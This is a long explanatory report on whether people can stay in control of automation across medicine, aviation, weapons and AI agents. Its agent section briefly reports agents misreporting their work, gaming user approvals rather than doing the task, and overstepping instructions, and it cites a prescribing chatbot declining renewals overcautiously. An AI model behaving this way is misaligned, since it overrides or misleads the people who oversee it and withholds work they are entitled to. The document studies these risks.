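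These results come from a small sample, and the reviewing doctors work for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. When the chatbot declined to renew and referred the patient to a doctor, the doctor thought it overly cautious in 31% of cases. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. That would save doctors' time, but it could also lead to more renewals that no doctor would have endorsed.

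Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the programme. They argued that every refill needs a fresh judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that a patient who goes without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every decision, and it reminded the board that its role is advisory. Several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, but the board's head said he and his colleagues learned of it from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

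The FDA could also object, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled no plan to intervene. Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. In an early update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits. The state plans to measure most of the benefits in later phases.

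### One pilot at the controls

An airliner can already do much of a pilot's work. FLYER describes an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while its two pilots kept their hands just above the controls. Airlines nevertheless need two pilots on the flight deck, and manufacturers and airlines have been interested in two ways of relaxing that requirement:

- In *extended minimum crew operations*, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. Both are at the controls for take-off and landing.
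- In *single-pilot operations*, one pilot flies the whole way.

The savings from the first are clearest on a long flight. Suppose a 12-hour flight carries three pilots so that two can always be at the controls. Each pilot can rest for four hours. If one pilot may fly alone during the ten hours of cruise, two pilots can take turns and rest for five hours each. The airline then needs a third fewer pilots on that route, and each gets an extra hour of rest. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, says the aim is to stretch the legal limits on flying time.

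EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, commissioned a three-year study of both ideas from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. African Pilot quotes the study's conclusion, published in June 2025, that nobody can currently show that even the cruise-only version is as safe as normal operations. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) gives the main reasons. A lone pilot may fall ill, tire or doze off, and has no colleague to catch mistakes. Current cockpit technology can't adequately offset these risks.

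Most of these reasons concern the remaining pilot's body, so a better autopilot wouldn't be enough. The aircraft would also have to detect that its pilot had stopped responding, then fly safely until the other pilot woke up and understood the situation.

Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, reports that nearly 77% of the pilots in a European Cockpit Association survey said they had had microsleeps in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. The association is a union with an interest in that result, and tired pilots may have been more likely to respond. But even a much lower figure would matter for a pilot flying alone. If each of two pilots is unresponsive 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are unresponsive only 0.01% of the time. Two pilots on the same night flight tend to get tired together, so the real benefit of a second pilot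 is smaller, but still large.

EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* doesn't permanently rule out single-pilot flight, and it presents its findings as the contractor's opinion. AFM.aero (2025) describes EASA's decision as a temporary pause during which Airbus is likely to continue its research. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, EASA wants cockpits to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide autonomous backups before it reconsiders the decision.

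The two-pilot rule has held for now, and the United States has tightened it for some small jets. On 29 September 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration ended exemptions that had allowed one pilot to fly certain Cessna Citations (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) says the exemption policy was 40 years old and covered about 1,250 aircraft.

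Unions strongly support the two-pilot rule. *Safety Starts With 2*, a campaign by the International Transport Workers' Federation, calls any reduction cost-cutting sold as innovation. But unions have lost this kind of dispute before. Many airliners used to carry a flight engineer as a third crew member. When manufacturers automated that work, American pilots' unions fought to keep the position, until a presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could fly the new aircraft safely. Union opposition probably delays changes more than it prevents them, and may matter less once the safety evidence favours automation.

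### Drones that finish an attack alone

A small attack drone normally depends on a radio link. Its operator watches the camera feed and steers until impact. Jamming can cut that link, and so can flying low behind a hill or building, which often happens just before the drone reaches its target. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have therefore used drones that can finish the attack alone:

1. The operator flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the screen.
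2. The software stores what the target looks like.
3. It searches each new camera image for the same object and steers towards it.
4. If the link fails, the drone keeps going.

A person still chooses the target, but makes the last decision earlier. At 100 km/h, a drone covers the final 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the link has failed, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian steps into its path or a soldier surrenders in that time. By Baum and Laux's test, the operator is in the loop when marking the target but not after the link fails.

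Drones can also search for targets themselves. An operator might send one to an area to attack any tank it recognises. The last human decision then comes at launch, perhaps half an hour before the strike, and covers a type of target in that area rather than a particular vehicle. The operator has to judge in advance whether anything else there might resemble a tank.

The military has a strong reason to accept this. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised Ukrainian drones' success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, a successful strike would take fewer than two drones on average, down from five to ten.

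Jamming doesn't always rule out human control, however. Both sides also fly drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Jammers can't affect the cable, so the operator can watch and steer until the end of the flight. But the cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits how far the drone can fly.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and a person doesn't have to approve each strike. The directive also requires realistic testing, operator training and compliance with the law of war.

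Autonomous weapons need extra review because, once activated, they can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before anyone develops it, and officials at the same level must approve it again before troops receive it. A semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need this review because it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. If it loses communications, it must not select a new target.

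| Weapon | Last human decision | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Drone steered over a cable until impact | Moments before impact | Outside its scope, as a manually guided weapon |
| Drone that follows a marked target | Marking the target | Semi-autonomous: no senior review |
| Drone that searches for a type of target | Launch | Autonomous: senior review twice |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while an operator watches | Switching it on or choosing not to stop it | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review |

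Defensive guns are exempt because they have to react quickly. A missile that appears 28 kilometres away and flies at 700 metres a second arrives in 40 seconds. An operator may have time to stop the gun from firing at a friendly aircraft, but can't select each of a dozen missiles in turn.

The directive gives commanders wide discretion. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and the department can change the policy without a vote in Congress. The human role can therefore shrink a great deal without anyone violating the directive.

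### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic sought a firmer commitment, asking for contractual assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which limits the use of its products in defence work.

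The company challenged the designation in two courts, with opposite results. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, the company requested a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

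The Pentagon's side has a reasonable argument that an elected government should decide how its forces fight, and that no commander wants a supplier who could change a system during an operation. But apart from a supplier's limits, the only protection against such uses comes from laws that leave many questions open and a directive that the department can change by itself. The rulings concern retaliation and security risk, so they don't settle whether a weapon needs a person to approve its targets, though they do show other suppliers that insisting on that approval can be expensive.

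### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement isn't a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance. It also doesn't rule out using AI to inform the decision, such as by interpreting radar and satellite warnings. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning from software makes the final decision but may have no independent way to check the warning. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review goes further by committing to keep a person in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision.

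This rule is more likely to last than most, because nuclear powers have little to gain by skipping a few minutes of human judgment, and a false alarm could kill millions. The main reason to abandon it is the fear that a surprise attack would kill the people who could order a response. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, but reportedly kept a crew in a bunker to make the final decision.

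### What Article 14 adds, and when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI in many fields. Providers must build in ways for people to override and stop a system, and oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where people use it. The provider is responsible for some oversight measures and the organisation using the system for others. That organisation must also assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act. Except under a special rule for biometric matches, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision.

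Vara presents its monitoring system as the human oversight that the Act requires. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight, which catches an individual error before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which uses patterns seen over days or weeks to correct the system. For mammograms that no radiologist reads, Vara offers only systemic oversight, which can protect later patients but won't help a woman whose cancer the software has just missed.

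Article 14 will directly govern medicine but not aviation or weapons, and its requirements are not yet a legal duty for medical devices. European lawmakers have postponed it until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, and until 2 December 2027 for other high-risk uses such as hiring. The Act excludes military systems and leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law, although EASA will have to take the Act's oversight requirements into account.

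### What weakens these rules and what sustains them

| Rule | Main pressure against it | Main support | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read each mammogram | Staff shortage | National guidelines, liability | Often one in Swedish regions that use AI; still two in Germany |
| A licensed person prescribes | Cost and access to doctors | Professional boards, liability | Waived in Utah, where doctors still approve each renewal |
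| Two pilots at the controls | Crew costs | Unions, fear of accidents | Has held |
| Human judgment over the use of force | Jamming and speed | Law of war, commanders' need for control | Still policy, but the decision can come much earlier |
| Human decision on nuclear use | Fear of a surprise attack | Fear of a false alarm | Has held, as far as outsiders can tell |

Staff shortages have so far weakened these rules more than cost has. Where radiologists are scarce, the realistic alternative to having AI read a scan may be having a person read it late, which makes it easier to argue for using AI. An airline that isn't allowed to fly with one pilot can still hire a second and raise fares. If pilots became so scarce that airlines had to cancel many flights, the same argument would apply to the two-pilot rule.

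A country that keeps a person in control of its weapons may lose a war to one that doesn't, whereas a hospital can wait for better evidence without the risk that a rival will destroy it. Jamming therefore puts strong pressure on countries to give up human control, because it can cut the link between a weapon and its operator. A country that wants to keep a person in control may have to invest in cables or better radios as well as write a policy.

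Liability helps keep a person involved in medicine because patients can sue a doctor who signs a negligent report. But a company can take over that responsibility. IDx, for example, carries malpractice insurance for the decisions of its eye test, so a court could still hold someone liable. Liability does less to protect the human role in war, because victims can rarely sue the army that attacked them.

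Organised professions differ in how much power they have. Pilots' unions can strike, and they oppose single-pilot flight on both sides of the Atlantic. Utah's medical board could only advise, and soldiers in most countries can't strike. It's hard to say how much the pilots' unions influenced EASA, because the study's safety findings alone would have justified a pause.

Accidents help sustain a rule requiring a person only when people can trace them to that person's absence. If an airliner crashed with one pilot at the controls, investigators would publish the cause and passengers would hear about it. A cancer in a mammogram that no person read may take two years to appear, and even the MASAI trial, with more than 100,000 women, did not establish whether AI had changed the number of interval cancers. A drone that hits the wrong car behind enemy lines may leave no witnesses and lead to no investigation.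 Aviation's rule has strong public support partly because crashes are visible, while medicine and the military would have to look deliberately for their failures.

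## Can the people who remain notice a fault and step in?

A rule that requires a second pilot in the cockpit or a doctor overseeing a prescribing chatbot doesn't make them good at catching the machine's mistakes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automation tends to make people worse at this. She was thinking of chemical plants and similar processes, where computers had taken over routine control and operators mostly watched.

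Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to handle the hardest cases without the practice that the easy ones used to provide. A practised operator can move a process to a new setting with a few small adjustments, but someone who has only watched for months may overshoot, correct too far the other way, and then not know whether the strange readings come from the original fault or from those corrections. Because people take over only when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual.

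Bainbridge also thought that early automated plants worked well partly because the people monitoring them had once run them by hand, and worried that their successors would never get that experience.

Even an operator who kept every skill would have trouble checking the computer. Companies install computers to make decisions faster than a person can, and from more information. The operator can't redo those decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge's description of this as "an impossible task" is too strong as a general rule, because recognising a bad result is often easier than producing a good one. A dispatcher who couldn't plan routes for 200 vans can still see that the software has sent one to a closed bridge.

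### Four steps against the clock

To intervene, a person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide to overrule the machine and make the correction. If each of these four steps has a 90% chance of success once the previous steps have succeeded, the intervention succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Making one step perfect raises that only to 73%, so a better alarm does little if the operator doesn't know how to respond.

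The steps also have to fit into the time available:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

A clerk checking tomorrow's stock orders has hours to notice a fault and step in, while a driver may have two or three seconds. The driver can get every step right and still fail by being too slow.

### How long can people watch for something rare?

During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for faint blips. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved round a blank clock face one step a second. Twelve times each half-hour it jumped two steps, and the person watching had to report each double jump.

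*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, describes a study in which detection accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and continued to fall more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. In later studies using many other tasks, most of the decline came within the first 20 to 35 minutes.

Bainbridge concluded from this work that nobody can watch effectively for much more than half an hour when very little happens, but the data are less extreme. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories in which people caught between two thirds and 85% of the signals at first, and between half and three quarters after 80 to 120 minutes. That loss is serious if each signal is a submarine, but the watchers were still useful.

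Psychologists still disagree about what declines as a watcher tires. The watcher may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or may see it just as well but want to be surer before reporting it. They may also have looked away or started daydreaming. The difference matters because an employer can encourage people to report doubtful cases, but that won't help someone who has looked away.

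Mackworth found that a half-hour break or even a telephone call could restore performance, and that telling people how well they were doing also helped. Urging them to be especially attentive made no difference, so reminding staff to stay alert after a missed fault probably won't help.

Laboratory signals are much more common than most real faults. Mackworth's subjects saw 24 double jumps an hour, which regularly reminded them what they were looking for. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures of baggage missed 7% of the target objects when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in 100 did. But some experiments with several displays and more demanding tasks found little or no decline in detection over several hours, though people missed many signals throughout. Monotony seems to be part of the problem, and job designers can reduce it.

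Bainbridge proposed leaving the monitoring to automatic alarms, but someone then has to notice when an alarm fails. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed in Detroit, killing all but one person on board, after the crew tried to take off without setting the wing flaps. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes how the crew relied on a warning system that should have caught the mistake but did not sound.

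### Taking over a process that someone else was running

An operator who has been running a process by hand knows what it was doing a minute ago and where it is heading. Bainbridge noted that operators in manual plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. A person who takes over from a failed computer starts without that knowledge.

In a navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), people chose routes with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by specialists, and then had to continue after it failed. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had been choosing for themselves. They had taken in the basic information about as well but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from making decisions to watching the system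 make them, and if they are right, giving the operator more screens won't solve the problem.

Kaber and Endsley then compared ten levels of automation, from the computer doing none of the work to doing all of it. Thirty students had to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes drifted to its centre. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the students had to take over from the computer three times, for a minute each. While the automation was working, students did best when they planned and the computer carried out the plan. But Endsley and Kaber's fuller report, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found that having the computer carry out the plan also made people worse at recovering when the automation failed.

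The participants were students playing a short game, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to a power plant. The general pattern has some support elsewhere. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes mixed results from the few studies that had systematically tested whether moderate automation keeps people ready to take over. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance but worsened performance after a failure. That harm was most likely once the machine moved from presenting information to choosing what to do.

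Automation can also hide a fault while it grows. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that an automatic controller that keeps compensating for a problem will disguise it until it is too large to handle. Two years later, an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific. The autopilot held the wings level, which concealed how unbalanced the aircraft had become. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the plane rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

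### Overruling a machine that is usually right

Someone who has noticed and understood a problem may still defer to the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%.

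The experiment shows that a trained person looking directly at the evidence can be persuaded to abandon a correct reading. It doesn't measure how many cancers radiologists would miss in a clinic, because no patient depended on those answers and the researchers chose the errors. Experience gave the radiologists some protection, which is one reason to care whether automation leaves people with less of it.

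### How quickly can drivers take back control?

Driving studies give the best measurements of how quickly people step in. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) reviewed 129 of them. On average, drivers took about 2.7 seconds to respond to a hazard or a request to take over, in which time a car at 65 mph travels nearly 80 metres. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone. They were faster if the situation was urgent, the warning used sound or vibration, or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

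After drivers first respond, they still need time to regain full control of the car. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering. Takeover times also vary widely between drivers, so an average can mislead designers. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over without any urgency, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Six seconds' notice would be enough for many of them but too short for others.

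Most of this research used simulators and participants who knew they might have to take over. Drivers who have gone months without being asked to do so could well be slower. In many of the experiments, a warning also alerted participants, so they didn't have to notice the problem themselves.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's accident report reconstructs the last few seconds:

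| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looks down, away from the road |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| The next 4 seconds | The software keeps changing its classification, and each change makes it ignore her earlier movement |
| 1.2 seconds | It predicts a collision but holds back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms |
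| About 1 second | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | A warning sounds, and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The car was still going 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. The warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres away, which was too late for anyone to use. A driver going 43 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 2.9 seconds' notice to stop before hitting someone.

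The investigators concluded that Vasquez would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been watching the road. They found that she had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and named her distraction as the probable cause. Research on vigilance explains lapses of attention better than it explains watching television at work, but it gives reason to expect that people in this job will look for something else to do.

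Uber had removed other protections. A few months earlier, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom checked the recordings. It also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, the built-in braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. The NTSB listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and failure to address their complacency among the contributing causes.

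Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns about oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Vasquez had a brake pedal and a view of the road, but Uber had designed the job to depend on one person's unbroken attention, and the car's alarm sounded too late for her to act.

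### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened when doctors at four Polish centres worked without such a system after they had begun using it.

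The centres introduced the AI in late 2021, and it then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, from about three months before its introduction and three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to allow for doctors getting used to the system. The same 19 doctors, who averaged nearly 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5.

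*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, points out that the study compared two periods without randomisation, was short and took place in one country. The time of year, a longer-term trend or a different mix of patients might explain the result. The later patients were slightly younger, which should mean fewer adenomas, but more of them were men, who tend to have more. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

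Workload is another possible explanation. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried, whether or not AI had affected their skills. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the additional adenomas doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous.

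Doctors with decades of practice also seem unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may have searched less carefully after getting used to a system that marked suspicious spots for them. This is no better for the patient, but a changed habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

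| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but after it was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors were clearly better or worse than at the start. The less experienced group still showed an apparent gain, but it almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for differences between patients, and three of the seven doctors in that group did at most 25 examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A large loss of skill is therefore less likely given these results, but they can't rule out a smaller one.

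There is also some evidence against Bainbridge's fear about the next generation. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. The sample is tiny, but a system that marks each polyp could plausibly teach trainees what to look for.

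Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots could still fly by hand quite well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what came next, and recognising failed instruments. Bainbridge expected both manual and thinking skills to fade, but these pilots' thinking skills seem to have declined more.

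### Approving what a software agent does

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or buying things. Its user often has to supervise it as well. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to this new kind of operator:

1. Agents can do costly or irreversible things that no test foresaw, so somebody has to check them as they work.
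2. Checking them takes sustained attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the task.
3. People who use agents for long periods get less practice in all of these.
4. Therefore "oversight degrades the overseer".

The user also has far more to check than a plant operator did. An agent can produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it may misreport what it has done. After dozens of harmless requests for permission, people develop approval fatigue and stop reading what they approve.

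Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that this could affect the next version of the agent. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the agent would get better at obtaining approval but not at the task.

The first two steps of the argument are hard to dispute. The evidence for the third comes mostly from programmers' self-reports and from research on other tasks, including a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A direct test would follow people for a year as they supervise agents and measure whether they catch fewer planted errors at the end than at the start. Because the results from Poland and Norway conflict, it is unclear whether such a test would find a decline.

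Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved 93% of its requests, according to a 2026 article by the company on the agent's permission system. They may have been approving requests without checking them, or most requests may have been fine. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 and someone who never reads them approves 100, so the approval rate barely distinguishes careful reviewers from careless ones.

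*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, also from Anthropic in 2026, found that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. With experience, users appear to move from being in the loop, where they approve each action, to being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and step in when needed. This may be a better use of their attention. The figures don't measure how many bad actions users missed, and people who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions probably differ from those who give up.

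### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Some failures happen too fast for any person to respond. Bainbridge advised that if a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and that if nobody can build a reliable one and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. She also advised automatic shutdown where shutting down is cheap and simple. Volvo's braking system in the Uber car was an automatic protection of this kind.

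For slower failures, people need alarms worth answering. If a machine has a real fault once every 1,000 hours and gives a false alarm every ten hours, only about one alarm in 100 is real, and the operator soon learns to ignore them. At Boston Medical Center, Deborah Whalen and colleagues (2014) reduced audible heart-monitor alarms on one ward by 89%, partly by removing warnings that needed no action, and reported no harm from missed alarms. Anthropic found that confining Claude Code to a restricted area of the computer cut permission requests by 84%, because actions that could do little damage there no longer needed approval.

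Software can take over some of the remaining approvals, but it also makes mistakes. When Anthropic tested an automatic checker on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the checker missed 17%. Finding out whether tired users would miss more or fewer would require testing them on the same cases.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest routinely planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans. Planted cases also make signals more frequent. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals did better afterwards, even when signals became rare. Bainbridge cautioned against making the computer itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling staff immediately that a case was a test should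 reduce that problem, and it gives them the feedback that helped Mackworth's subjects.

Making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's can help them decide when to overrule it. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar methods reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that picks its software by user satisfaction may reject those designs.

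Rotation has mixed support. Short breaks clearly help people who watch screens. In one 1958 experiment, 30 seconds off every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. The evidence that alternating between work with and without AI preserves skill is less clear. The Polish doctors already alternated, because the system was off on some days, but their detection rate still fell. Either alternating didn't protect them or AI didn't cause the drop.

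People also need to know whose decision counts. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, a controller told a Russian airliner to descend while its collision-avoidance system commanded a climb. The crew obeyed the controller. The other aircraft descended as its own system commanded, and the collision killed 71 people. Aviation authorities afterwards made explicit that pilots must follow the system. Clear rules about authority can therefore put a machine's command ahead of a person's. Where a person has the power to stop a machine, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that this person shouldn't benefit from letting it continue or have to meet an output target.

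A supervisor will also hesitate to shut down a whole factory over a slight doubt. The smaller interventions that Herrmann proposes would help, especially because they expire on their own, so nobody has to remember to restart a process or change a threshold back.

People won't keep catching faults for long if they find the job pointless. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't see whether their comments changed anything. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more interesting, and sharing examples gave them more contact with one another. They still doubted that their feedback had any effect, understandably, since the lecturer used it to update the assistant only once.

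The most direct answer to Bainbridge's original problem is for operators to practice without the automation. She suggested running the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or using a simulator where that would be too risky. Some operators apparently wanted to work by hand anyway. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to keep the staff from switching it to manual. Casner's results suggest that practice should include diagnosing faults and keeping track of the situation as well as handling the controls.

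For a control room with 25 staff, four hours of practice a month each would take 1,200 hours a year, or about two thirds of a full-time job. Most plants can afford that, but it is hard to defend in a budget when nobody has had to intervene for a year. Bainbridge saw it as perhaps the final irony that the systems that fail least may need the most spending on operator training, because they give operators the least experience.

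## Can an automated service be stopped and its work done by hand?

An ambulance service can switch off its dispatch software in a second, but it can keep sending ambulances only if the dispatchers have radios, a map and some idea of which crews are free. Being able to stop a system is therefore separate from being able to do its work by hand. The intervention argument requires that somebody have a control that stops the machine, and the ability to do the work by hand affects how willing anyone is to use that control.

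An automated system that can't pause without danger can be stopped safely only if something else is ready to take over its work. If an autopilot shuts down in flight, a pilot or another machine has to take over at once.

### Who can stop a machine, and from where?

| Means of halting | Who can use it | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop button | Anyone within reach | Somebody being there and seeing the danger |
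| Automatic safe stop | Nobody: the machine triggers it | Sensors that detect the fault, and a safe place to stop |
| Remote command | Control-room staff, or an intruder with their password | A working network, and software that obeys |
| Cutting the power | Site staff or the power company | Access to the right switch, and no batteries or generators that take over |

The emergency button is the simplest way to stop a machine. Pressing it usually breaks a circuit, so a cut cable also stops the machine. Some buttons remove power immediately. Others brake the machine first, because without power a heavy arm might fall or a fast spindle might keep turning.

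A remote command can stop a whole fleet, but it may not arrive when the network is down. Designers can work around this by making each machine stop unless it keeps receiving a "carry on" signal. But a jammer or a broken router can then halt every machine at once, perhaps in bad places, as when Waymo's cars stood still at dark traffic lights in San Francisco.

Cutting the power stops an automated service whatever its software does, but cars and mobile robots carry batteries. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running through a power cut, so anyone shutting one down would have to disable those too. A software agent can also run in several data centres at once, so to stop it, its owner may have to shut down every copy and cancel the passwords and keys it holds.

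### A car without a brake pedal

A brake pedal lets a person stop a car without a network connection. The 1995 US federal brake standard requires a pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to drop both requirements for vehicles designed never to have a human driver. The requirements would still apply to cars that keep manual controls.

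Under the proposal described in Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a car without a brake pedal would need onboard systems that can apply the brakes without a signal from outside. The required stopping distance would stay the same, and a brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat.

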